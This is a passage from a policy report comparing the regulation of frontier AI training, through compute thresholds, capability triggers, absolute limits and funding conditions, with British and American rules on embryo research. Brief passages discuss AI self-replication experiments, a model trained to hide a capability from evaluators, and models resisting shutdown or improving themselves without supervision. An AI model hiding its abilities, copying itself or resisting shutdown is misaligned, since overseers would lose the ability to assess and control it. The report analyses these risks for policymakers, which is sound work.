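Reviewing a run in advance is also difficult because a developer may not decide on its post-training until pretraining is over. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. That makes sense for duties that last as long as the model does, but in a permit system one approval would cover years of further training. A permit would therefore have to state a total amount of computation, and the developer would have to apply again before exceeding it.

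No training threshold counts the computation a model uses when it answers questions. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The model was trained to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks the longer it ran. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Anyone who can afford more chips can also get better results from an approved model without training it again.

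Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, opens another gap because the Commission does not count the computation that went into the large model. Suppose the trillion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens, and the developer trains a model of 20 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on it takes about 1.2 × 10^23. The total is about a fifth of the European threshold, although the small model owes much of its ability to a training run that used more than fifty times as much computation. But if the large model's computation were counted, even a weak model derived from a frontier model would need review.

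Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The Commission does not count experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research into more efficient training techniques. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if an AI model covered by the law discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply, because the lesson was not learnt only by humans. The developer might then have to count the experiments that led to the discovery, and it is hard to say where the count would stop.

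Thresholds can also cover too many models. As computation becomes cheaper, ordinary models cross a threshold meant for exceptional ones. California's legislators amended SB 1047 for this reason, so that it covered only models whose training computation cost at least $100 million. A model's purpose is also hard to infer from its size. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times its usual guide figure for a general-purpose model, that would still fall outside the rules if it could only model the weather.

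The EU has built some flexibility into its threshold. A developer can contest its model's status by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, using forecasts of test scores if the model is unfinished. It cannot cite promised safety measures, because they do not change what the model can do. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can change the threshold.

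### Triggers based on capability

A legislature could instead write the abilities it fears into the law, as the Sanders-Casar bill does for its permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, a system is superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

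A reviewer could not apply this test to the planned run in the example. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can check which abilities it exhibits or how easily it could be modified. The reviewer would have to rely on a forecast, and forecasts of particular abilities are often wrong.

Even a finished model would be hard to classify. The summary does not state whether human performance means that of an ordinary adult or a leading expert, or how many domains make a broad range. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability at most tasks. Depending on how strictly the terms are read, the ban might cover products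 already on sale or nothing yet built. Anyone who breaks it could face up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know which reading applied.

The part about disempowering humanity is harder still, because the only conclusive test would be a catastrophe. The HFEA faced a milder form of this problem in 2006, when researchers at King's College London and Newcastle University applied to put human nuclei into animal eggs. It held that the resulting hybrids were human embryos in law unless someone could clearly prove that they could never develop normally. The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology pointed out in 2007 that the only way to find out was to implant one in a woman, which was illegal. It called the argument circular, and added that if the hybrids could not develop normally, research on them would be completely unregulated.

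AI evaluators have more options than embryologists did. They can test parts of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer system, separately in a closed environment, but only once they have a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

Under the bill, the new department would decide which systems the pause covered, so coverage would not depend on this definition alone. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that had already been built.

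A capability test could work before training if evaluators applied it to the developer's previous model. A law could require a company to get permission for any larger run once its best model can do, say, most of the work of an AI researcher. The test would miss a new developer with no previous model, and it would give little warning of a sudden jump in ability from one model to the next.

### Triggers based on the developer

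Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development, or on computation. American regulators already take this approach in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has between five and ten frontier developers.

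If a law regulated AI companies rather than individual training runs, a company could not escape it by trimming a run to just below a threshold or by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Regulators could also look at risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an insider. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue only about whom to regulate. They deliberately leave open what the companies would have to do, so they are not arguing for licensing training runs.

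Embryo law also regulates who does the work and where. Under the 1990 Act, a licence covers named premises and puts one individual, the "person responsible", in charge of the work done there. That person must ensure that the staff are suitable and that the equipment and procedures are adequate. An AI permit could likewise name the data centres where a run may take place and an executive responsible for it.

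But British law considers people and premises only when deciding who may have a licence, not who needs one. A large hospital that never handles embryos outside the body needs no embryo licence, while a lone scientist who makes a single embryo does. A spending threshold for AI would exempt the equivalent of that scientist. This is reasonable on the assumption that only rich companies can train dangerous models. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but distillation and better training methods weaken that assumption each year.

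A spending threshold also doesn't determine which of a company's many runs need review. Among developers above its computation threshold, California reserves the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### What a reviewer could apply before training

| Trigger | Evidence needed before the run | What it would miss | What it would catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned computation | Model size, amount of data, chip reservations | Distilled or unusually efficient models; gains from longer computation in use | Large runs that only repeat what others have done |
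| Abilities of the planned model | A reliable forecast, which nobody can yet make | Models that turn out stronger than forecast | Models that turn out weaker than forecast |
| Abilities of the developer's previous model | Test results | Newcomers; sudden jumps in ability | Larger runs for a narrow, harmless purpose |
| The developer's spending | Company accounts | Small companies with efficient methods | Routine experiments at large companies |

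Planned computation and company spending are the most practical starting points, because a reviewer can check both against records that exist before training. They also work well together, since spending could determine which companies must file training plans, and computation could determine which plans need full review. The regulator would still need the power to review smaller runs, mainly to deal with distillation and newcomers.

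Failing to review a dangerous run is a worse error than reviewing a harmless one, which delays the developer by some weeks. That is a reason to set the thresholds low and let developers of harmless runs get exempted quickly, as the EU does. But European developers can keep training while they wait for an answer. A permit system would make them wait to start, so a slow regulator would do much more harm.

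The HFEA's handling of the hybrid embryos is a warning. Scientists said early in 2006 that they might want to make them, and the HFEA received applications that November. In January 2007 it decided that the work probably fell within its remit, but it postponed the applications until it had consulted the public, and expected to consider them in September. A professor at King's told the MPs, "We cannot start." The MPs called the HFEA's failure to prepare short-sighted.

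Parliament then took until 2008 to rewrite the definition of an embryo, seven years after the High Court had exposed its weakness. AI methods change faster. Within a year of o1's release, nearly every other frontier developer had copied its approach. A regulator of training runs would need the power to revise its own thresholds without waiting for a new law, as the European Commission can.

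## Setting limits that no permission can lift

A regulator that can approve projects will come under pressure to approve more of them, so legislatures sometimes forbid it to approve certain things. Britain's 1990 Act lets the HFEA license many kinds of embryo research, but it also lists what "a licence cannot authorise", including keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of a 14-day period, which starts on the day the process of creating the embryo began and excludes any time the embryo was frozen. The HFEA cannot make an exception to this fourteen-day rule for any scientific purpose.

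### Why the committee chose fourteen days

The primitive streak is a thin line of cells on the embryonic disc, the small part of the embryo that will become the body. It shows where the head-to-tail axis will run, and the cells around it begin to separate into the layers that form the organs. Until about this time, the embryo can split into identical twins. A disc may develop one streak, two or none, so nobody can tell before then whether it will produce an individual. Jenny Croft, an official who worked for the Warnock committee, thought this argument had persuaded most of its members. The committee also considered whether an embryo can feel pain, which it cannot do without a nervous system.

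Biology alone did not determine the limit. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, traces the decision through the committee's papers and interviews with those involved. According to one paper from autumn 1983, most proposed cut-off points depended on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, so a technical breakthrough could overturn them. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, described developmental landmarks that might justify a limit instead. A Home Office inspector had suggested 20 days, but in December the members chose 14 and tied that number to the primitive streak and to the point at which an embryo in the womb finishes implanting.

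Mary Warnock saw no objection to experiments at any stage, according to a memo Croft wrote that October, but she accepted that public feeling demanded a limit. She later told Franklin that a biological landmark alone would not have worked, because another scientist would have proposed a more important one, or someone would have claimed that a particular embryo was developing late. Days could be crossed off on a calendar, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

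Seven of the committee's 16 members dissented from its proposals on embryo research. Three opposed all such research, and four others opposed creating embryos for it. Neither group asked for a different number of days. Parliament was more hostile at first. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban the research, although it later ran out of time. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) attributes the reversal by 1990 to a united scientific lobby and growing divisions among religious opponents. Warnock, in an interview that BioEdge excerpts, credited the definite number of days. She was defending her own committee's work, but a firm limit probably helped scientists reassure doubtful MPs.

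A US government advisory board had already proposed the number in 1979 (Baker Institute, 2022). Congress never made it law, but American scientists used it as a guide. Countries including Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Japan and India adopted the limit in laws or guidelines.

### Twenty-six years without a cost

When the committee chose 14 days, scientists could keep a human embryo alive for only five or six, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. The limit therefore did not prevent any experiment that scientists were able to do at the time.

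This made the bargain easy for scientists to accept, because they gained legal protection for work they were already doing and gave up only work that was still impossible. It also means that the rule's first decades are poor evidence that scientists will respect a limit that stops work they are able to do. Croft, at least, had foreseen the difficulty. She told Franklin that the committee did not want to justify its limit by what was technically possible, because it would have no defence once "some clever person" kept an embryo going for 21 days.

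### When the limit began to bind

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported growing human embryos for about 13 days. They stopped the experiments because of the limit. Scientists and ethicists soon called for a review, but a Nuffield Council workshop found no strong reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments.

Until 2021, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which many funders and journals follow, prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days. That year the society removed the prohibition and suggested that specialist reviewers could consider longer experiments case by case, if the country's law allowed them and the public broadly supported them. The change had no legal effect in Britain, where a statute sets the limit. It mattered more in places such as the United States, where only professional guidelines restricted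 privately funded scientists.

In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to modernise the 1990 Act. In 2024 its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced that it wanted to extend the limit to 28 days, as the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, reported in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. From about 28 days, researchers can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or termination, but the two weeks before that are largely hidden from them. Supporters hope that studying this period will help explain miscarriages, heart defects and conditions such as spina bifida.

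Opponents reply that scientists have barely begun to use the second week, which they could not reach until 2016, and that an embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in a womb. A 28-day limit would be just as easy to count, but most of the original reasons for 14 days would no longer apply, because by then the streak has formed and twinning is no longer possible. Supporters would need a new moral reason for stopping there, most likely that the embryo still cannot feel anything.

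The other objection is that a limit moved as soon as it gets in the way was never really a limit. The Nuffield Council counters with the view that a limit is like a fence, where society stops to decide whether to go further. The British public seems fairly open to extending the limit. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48 per cent favoured extending it to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep it at 14 days and 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research entirely.

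Ten years after the first 13-day cultures, Britain still has the 14-day limit. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, complained in The House's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that the government had not formally answered the HFEA's 2023 proposals. The council has been reviewing the rule with the help of about 200 people in community discussions and just over 100 at a citizens' summit. Participants were not asked to vote, as the council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule* explains, and the final report will set out options rather than argue for one. The council first promised the report for summer 2026 and then for the autumn. It had apparently not appeared by the start of December, when the council's *Public dialogue* page was presenting three imagined futures for the rule.

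### Embryo models, which have no day one

Meanwhile, scientists have found another way to study the forbidden weeks, using embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate part or all of an early embryo. Researchers made the first human models in 2021, according to Cave (2025), in *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures*. Some imitate the blastocyst, and others imitate only one region, such as the developing spinal cord and the muscle and bone beside it, at a stage an embryo reaches around day 28. Models of whole embryos have so far stopped developing and broken down within days.

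British regulators do not generally treat these embryo models as embryos. No egg is involved, so Parliament's 2008 wording about eggs undergoing "any other process" does not cover them. The 14-day count would also make little sense. A model can begin at a stage that an embryo reaches only after several days, skip stages and develop at its own speed, so the number of days since a scientist put the cells in a dish is a poor measure of how far it has developed.

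A court could still decide that an advanced embryo model is a "live human embryo", much as the judges in the 2003 cloning case extended the Act to embryos made without fertilisation. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warned in 2026 that a similar reading of the law in Australia had effectively halted the research. Cave distinguishes models, which imitate an embryo, from possible future replicas, which would reproduce one closely. She would plan for replicas now because nobody can predict exactly when a model will become one, but she does not think the law must always treat even a replica as an embryo.

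British scientists currently follow a voluntary code that PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published in 2024. It recommends an oversight committee and a register of projects. Later that year, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* supported the code but recommended that Parliament ban the transfer of a model into the womb of a woman or an animal. It also proposed an interim threshold, under which researchers would not develop models that could feel pain or be aware, or use models to explore growing a baby outside the body. The threshold would also rule out models of late-stage embryos genetically altered to prevent pain or awareness. Otherwise, a scientist could satisfy the rule about pain by disabling the nerves.

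The stem cell society updated its guidelines in 2025. It dropped the distinction between models of the whole embryo and models of its parts, and asked that every three-dimensional model have a scientific justification, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It kept its ban on transferring a model to a womb and added a ban on growing one to the point where it might survive as a baby. Like the British code, the guidelines set no maximum number of days for growing a model.

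*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models*, published in *Cell* in January 2026, proposes fixed stages at which research would stop. Its basic principle is that no embryo model should become able to feel. Ordinary research would stop when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, has closed, or when the model has both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that form muscle and bone. An embryo reaches this point around day 28. With stricter oversight, research could continue to the equivalent of day 56, which the paper places well before the earliest stage at which anyone seriously argues that feeling begins.

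These are developmental landmarks of the kind Warnock thought people would dispute. Scientists need them again because an embryo model's age in days no longer shows what stage it has reached. There is no agreement yet on which features matter. In September, *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) reported on another ethical framework, from the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues.

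### Could an AI limit work like fourteen days?

The original rule had four useful features. Anyone could count the days, and an inspector could check them against dated records. The limit fell well before the embryo could suffer. It was also far beyond what scientists were doing, so they gave up almost nothing by accepting it. The table compares the rule with three limits that people have suggested for AI.

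| Limit | Countable | Checkable by an outsider | Reached before harm | Far from current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, in 1990 | Yes | Yes, from laboratory records | Yes | Yes |
| 14 days, since 2016 | Yes | Yes, from laboratory records | Yes | No |
| No AI that can copy itself | No | Only by testing a trained model | Yes, if the tests are secure | No |
| No AI that improves itself unsupervised | Only if the law counts something like human approvals | Partly, from company logs | Probably | Less so each year |
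| A cap on training computation | Yes | Largely, from chip use | Uncertain | Only if the cap is very high |

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They called this a red line, but in this report's terms it is a permission rule, because a person can lift it by giving approval. An absolute limit would forbid self-copying and self-improvement even if the company's managers approved them.

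A limit set at self-replication may come too late. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models, equipped with suitable software, had made working copies of themselves in at least half of their trials. Copying files on a machine the researchers controlled is much easier than surviving on the open internet, where a model would have to find computers, pay for them and avoid being shut down. A legislature could set the limit at one of these harder steps. But these abilities develop gradually, and there is no count of days, as there is for embryos, to settle arguments about which step to choose. Evaluators could also tell whether a model had reached the limit only after it had been trained.

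Such a limit would also need something like the Nuffield Council's clause on altered embryo models, because a developer could train a model to fail the standard replication tests but keep the underlying ability. The law would have to forbid training a model to hide the ability, as well as the ability itself.

Unsupervised self-improvement is harder to define. Developers already use models to write code, produce training data and run experiments for the next generation. Supervision becomes nominal somewhere between a programmer accepting a suggested line of code and a model designing its own successor, but no single moment marks the change. A law could set a simpler test by forbidding any training run that a named person has not approved in writing, or any automated research that continues for more than a set number of hours without a person reviewing it. An inspector could check the dates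 and signatures. The danger is that a manager could sign without understanding the work, and an inspector could not tell this from the records.

A cap on computation is the closest equivalent to the limit on days in embryo research. Suppose a law forbade any run above 10^27 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100 chips working at half their top speed would take about 234 days to reach that figure, and a million would take about 23. An inspector could use a company's chip records to estimate when a run would reach the cap.

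An embryo in its fourteenth day is at much the same stage today as it would have been in 1984, but the abilities that 10^27 FLOP can produce grow as training methods improve. As with embryo models, the number an inspector can count gradually stops matching what the limit is meant to control. A cap on compute would have to fall over time just to keep the same level of risk out of reach.

It would also be hard to set a cap that leaves as much room before it restricts anyone as the embryo rule did. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used for the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At fourfold growth, a cap set at two and a half times the largest existing run would start to restrict training in about eight months. A cap that left training unrestricted for five years would have to be roughly a thousand times the largest existing run.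 Few people who fear the next generation of models would expect a cap that high to take effect before harm occurred.

The AI limits that are still far from normal practice mostly concern things no leading developer openly wants to do, such as releasing a model built to spread copies of itself and resist shutdown, or letting a model start a major training run that no person has approved. These limits resemble the proposed ban on putting an embryo model in a womb, which would not hinder scientists at present. Legislators could probably pass such bans quickly, and a ban is easier to defend later if it is in place before anyone has a stake in breaking it. The ban on unapproved training runs may soon constrain developers, since Amodei already wants a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. None of these bans would restrain the training runs that companies are planning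 now. A limit that did would burden companies immediately, and its supporters would have to argue for it without the advantage that Warnock had.

### Who may move the limit

Any limit on AI will need changing more often than the embryo rule. If only a new statute can change the limit, companies cannot quietly win concessions from the regulator, and anyone who wants a change must argue for it in public. But changing a statute can take years. The Department of Health consulted the public on updating the 1990 Act in 2005, Parliament passed the changes in 2008, and it has not comprehensively revised the Act since. An AI cap that took three years to revise could become far too loose in the meantime.

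A regulator can act faster, as the European Commission can with its threshold for systemic risk. But if the regulator can also raise a cap, companies will treat the cap as negotiable. The 1990 Act avoids this problem because ministers can forbid further uses of embryos by regulation, but extending the 14-day limit requires a new Act.

Parliament can also decide in advance that a particular restriction may be loosened by a simple vote. The 2008 Act let ministers propose regulations to permit mitochondrial donation, a treatment that uses part of another woman's egg to prevent inherited disease. Both Houses had to approve the regulations, and did so in 2015. This took far less parliamentary time than passing a new Act would have, and elected members still made the decision. This approach works only for changes that the drafters foresee.

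Each French bioethics law since 1994 has required Parliament to re-examine the subject within five or seven years. Parliament has been late every time, revising the 1994 law in 2004, the 2004 law in 2011 and the 2011 law in 2021. Still, France has revised its rules three times while Britain has done so once. Another French revision is approaching, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what it might mean for embryos, stem cells and embryo models. A deadline gives reformers a regular opportunity and spares a government from having to choose to raise a controversial subject.

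Britain may soon add a further method, the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator supervises a limited trial under adapted rules. The government's planned Regulating for Growth Bill would create powers to set up sandboxes in several sectors, including AI. Cave, writing for PET, welcomes the powers as a way for regulators to learn about embryo models before Parliament settles permanent rules. A sandbox suits a technology whose trials a regulator can stop and contain. It would be a poor way to find out whether a cap on dangerous AI training is too strict, because the trial would be a training run that the cap exists to prevent.

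AI regulation could combine the British and French methods. A statute could set the cap and let the regulator lower it at once, while any increase would need a vote in the legislature. A compulsory annual review would keep the cap up to date. The law should state that the old cap stays in force if the review is late, so that a company cannot gain permission for a larger run by delaying the vote.

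## Attaching conditions to public money

Britain can enforce its limits on embryo research because working without a licence is a crime. The United States has no such federal law, and since the 1970s it has controlled the field mainly through its budget. At different times the government has made funding depend on a review that nobody could carry out, barred agencies from paying for the work, and barred a regulator from considering applications. Only the ban on considering applications binds scientists who take no public money. This matters for AI because the companies that train frontier models pay for the work themselves.

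### A review that nobody could give

A 1975 rule barred the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare from funding any IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal and advised whether it was ethically acceptable. The department included the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The board did not exist until 1978, when Secretary Joseph Califano appointed thirteen members. *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards* lists a philosopher, a professor of Christian ethics and a department-store executive alongside the doctors and lawyers.

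After hearings around the country, the board concluded in 1979 that IVF research was ethically acceptable. It thought an embryo deserved great respect but not necessarily the full rights of a person. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that federal funding might follow.

The board's charter lapsed in 1980, and no later secretary appointed a new board. The rule requiring its advice stayed in force, so the department could not fund any IVF proposal until Congress dropped the requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. Few people noticed the change. EWTN's *The Case of the Missing Moratorium*, a hostile account from a Catholic broadcaster, describes congressional aides who could not remember the measure a year later.

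For thirteen years, the United States had a ban that no legislator had voted for and no official had to defend. Applicants could not appeal, because nobody had refused their applications. Doctors continued to offer IVF to paying patients. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Board to Monitor Fetal Research*, two medical societies set up a board in 1991 to write guidelines for reproductive and fetal research, citing the government's failure to regulate it. The board could advise researchers but had no public money to withhold.

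A board that does meet can have almost the same effect if its members oppose the work. In 2020 the first Trump administration sent proposals for research on fetal tissue to a new review board, which rejected nearly all of them. Many of the board's members opposed abortion, according to Scientific American. The Biden administration lifted the restrictions the next year.

### The ban on spending

After Congress removed the need for an ethics board, NIH asked a panel of ethicists, policy analysts and patients' advocates which embryo research it should fund. In its September 1994 report, the panel supported research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, if the donors consented, and the creation of some embryos for research. President Clinton immediately rejected the proposal to create embryos.

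Republicans won control of Congress that November and went further. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment by two of its members, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, to the bill that funds the health department. According to Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, the House never voted on it separately. Clinton signed it into law on 26 January 1996 as part of a bill to keep the government running after two shutdowns.

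The amendment bars the use of "funds made available in this Act" to create human embryos "for research purposes". It also bars their use for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" greater than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. For research that offers the fetus no benefit, those rules permit only minimal risk. The amendment therefore also bars this funding for some studies that aim to keep embryos alive, such as a test of an unproven culture fluid.

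The opening words of the Dickey-Wicker rider limit it to the money in one Act for one budget year, and it creates no crime. Restricting other departments' money therefore requires a separate provision. A provision that funds fertility treatment for veterans adopts Dickey-Wicker by cross-reference. The ERLC, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, objects to that provision but welcomes the cross-reference.

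Congress has renewed the rider every year. According to the Congressional Research Service, both chambers put it in section 508 of their health bills for fiscal 2026, and the President signed that year's funding into law on 3 February 2026. Temporary legislation has since extended government funding at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). Such extensions normally keep the previous year's conditions.

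### Deriving cells and using them

Because of the rider, James Thomson's group needed private money to derive the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Once derived, though, the cells could multiply in any laboratory, and it was unclear whether NIH could pay for experiments on them.

Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded that NIH could pay for experiments on stem cells if someone else had paid to derive them. Deriving a stem cell line destroys an embryo, and the rider forbids spending public money on that. But later experiments on the cells involve no embryo, because stem cells are not organisms and cannot develop into a person on their own.

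Opponents thought Rabb's reading defeated the purpose of the rider, because a government that pays for research on stem cells gives private laboratories a reason to destroy more embryos to supply them. But the reading was natural, since the rider forbids particular uses of money and does not mention the demand that other spending may create.

The rider's wording hardly changed over the next three decades, but presidents drew very different policies from it.

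| From | Stem cell lines eligible for federal research money |
|---|---|
| August 2000, under Clinton | Lines that others had derived from leftover embryos with private money |
| August 2001, under George W. Bush | Only lines that existed on 9 August 2001 |
| 2009, under Obama | Lines from leftover embryos, once NIH had approved them |
| January 2026, under Trump | Lines already approved, with no review of new ones |

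Bush chose the cut-off date to let research continue without rewarding further destruction of embryos. His administration announced that about 60 lines qualified, but only about 21 ever became available to researchers. Some of the rest failed to grow, and the owners of others did not share them. Congress twice passed bills to overturn the policy, and Bush vetoed both.

Obama's 2009 order led to a lawsuit, *Sherley v. Sebelius*, brought by two scientists who worked on adult stem cells and competed for the same grants. They argued that an experiment on embryonic stem cells was part of "research in which" embryos are destroyed, because it could not happen without that destruction. In August 2010 a federal judge agreed and ordered NIH to stop funding the work. An appeals court suspended the order within weeks and overturned it in 2011 by two votes to one. The majority found the rider ambiguous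 and NIH's reading reasonable. The litigation ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The appeals judges had relied on a doctrine that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. An agency applying a vague funding condition to AI could no longer count on that deference.

The most recent change came in January 2026, when NIH stopped reviewing applications to add new lines to its registry, the list of those that its grant holders may use (NIH, 2026). It cited a fall in applications and the rise of alternatives, such as adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. A scientist with a new line now needs a review that nobody will carry out, as happened when the ethics board lapsed in 1980. The pause does much less damage than that lapse did, because the 503 lines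 already on the list remain available.

Senator Chuck Grassley and several colleagues want NIH to permanently stop accepting new lines and close the registry, according to a letter from Grassley (2026). The Progress Educational Trust reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research has asked NIH to lift the pause and warned that the pause could disrupt clinical research on serious neurological and metabolic diseases.

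### Where the work went

None of these funding rules made embryo research illegal. Scientists with private money could create, clone or destroy embryos without federal approval wherever state law allowed it. Researchers in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. Oregon had no law on cloning, according to *Part Four*, a survey of American cloning policy in The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes cloning.

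Most university scientists also had federal grants, however, and had to keep the two kinds of work apart. They had reason to be careful after NIH cut its ties with the geneticist Mark Hughes in 1997 over embryo work with federally funded equipment. Thomson used a separate laboratory for his 1998 experiments. Under Bush's policy, universities that wanted to study newer lines labelled equipment by who had paid for it and bought second microscopes, freezers and incubators, which added expense without protecting any embryo.

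States also funded stem cell research. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on it over ten years. By The New Atlantis's count, New York had given more than $300 million since 2007. But in 2014 alone, NIH gave California's researchers $3.4 billion for all kinds of medical research, more than the state's stem cell programme was to spend in ten years. Few universities could risk losing that income, so they had a strong reason to accept the conditions attached to it.

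State money also came with conditions. California forbade paying women for research eggs beyond their direct expenses. The Oregon team had paid its egg donors up to $5,000 each, so laboratories with California state funding could not use the Oregon cell lines. Other states used their budgets to discourage the research. Since 2007, Missouri's legislature has regularly restricted cloning research in its spending bills.

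### The ban on reviewing

Anyone in the United States who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. This prior review applies regardless of who funds the trial.

Since fiscal 2016, a rider in the bill that funds the FDA has barred the agency from spending money on applications for trials in which researchers deliberately create or alter a human embryo so that it carries "a heritable genetic modification" (quoted in Wagner, *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*). A heritable modification is a change to an embryo's genes that the resulting person could pass on to children.

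If the rider had only required the FDA to ignore these applications, researchers might have argued that the applications took effect automatically after 30 days. The drafters prevented this by adding that no such application may go into effect. A trial is illegal without an application in effect, so a clause about the FDA's budget also works as a ban on trials at private clinics. It does not cover laboratory research on edited embryos that nobody intends to place in a womb, because that work needs no FDA application.

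The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, which Britain permits under licence. Nita Lowey, the Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2019, called the rider a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of individual cases, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*. She also complained that Congress had first adopted it without debate, and thought the health policy committees should decide the matter.

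That year Sanford Bishop, who chaired the subcommittee that drafts the FDA's budget, left the rider out of his bill to start a discussion that had never taken place. The full committee restored it within two weeks. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a breast cancer survivor, told colleagues that she might have passed a dangerous mutation to her three children, and that editing might one day remove it from her family. Jeff Fortenberry, whose daughter had needed twelve operations for heart defects, credited medical progress with her survival but warned against leaving the ethics to "maverick bioengineers". Lowey and Bishop accepted the rider as a safeguard until the health committees acted.

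Seven years later, those committees have not replaced it. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version, section 734 of H.R. 8646, on 4 June 2026. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, who practise FDA law, doubt in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (2026) that much research of this kind is under way, but they see the clause as a possible step towards tighter restrictions. The House Appropriations Committee presents it simply as a provision it has retained.

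The embryo riders show that a compulsory annual vote may not keep a limit on AI up to date. Both expire every year, and Congress has renewed them with little discussion because removing one takes more effort than leaving it in.

### How little of AI the public pays for

A rider modelled on Dickey-Wicker might forbid spending federal money on any training run above a set size unless an independent reviewer had approved it. It would bind universities, national laboratories and companies working under research grants, hardly any of which train frontier models.

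Civilian federal spending on AI research was about $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their total could reach $740 billion, nearly 250 times the federal research figure. The comparison is rough, because the companies' total includes warehouses and computers that serve customers, and the federal figure leaves out military research. But even if the government spent ten times as much, it would spend only about 4 per cent of what the companies plan to.

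A funding ban pushed some embryo research out of public institutions and into private laboratories. Frontier AI training is already private, so a similar ban would mostly restrict academics, including those who study how to make models safer. Such a ban could still set a standard for publicly owned computers. El Capitan, a government supercomputer in California used mainly for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, less than half the number used in the largest commercial runs.

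### What else the government can withhold

Companies want more from government than research grants. Contracts, land, electricity, tax relief and export permissions could all carry a condition that the recipient submit its large training runs for review.

Representative Ron Paul repeatedly proposed that the government refuse any contract to an organisation that had carried out research cloning in the previous year. Congress never took up the proposal. It was much broader than Dickey-Wicker, because it would have made all of an organisation's federal contracts depend on work done with its own money.

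Government contracts are still small next to AI companies' investments. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about a thousandth of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. A developer could give up such a contract if the condition meant delaying a major model by several months. The government would lose too, because its agencies increasingly depend on the same few suppliers.

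A president who tried to impose a broad condition without Congress would also face a legal problem. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. Several courts blocked the order because the law on government purchasing did not clearly authorise it. Congress could explicitly authorise such a condition for AI.

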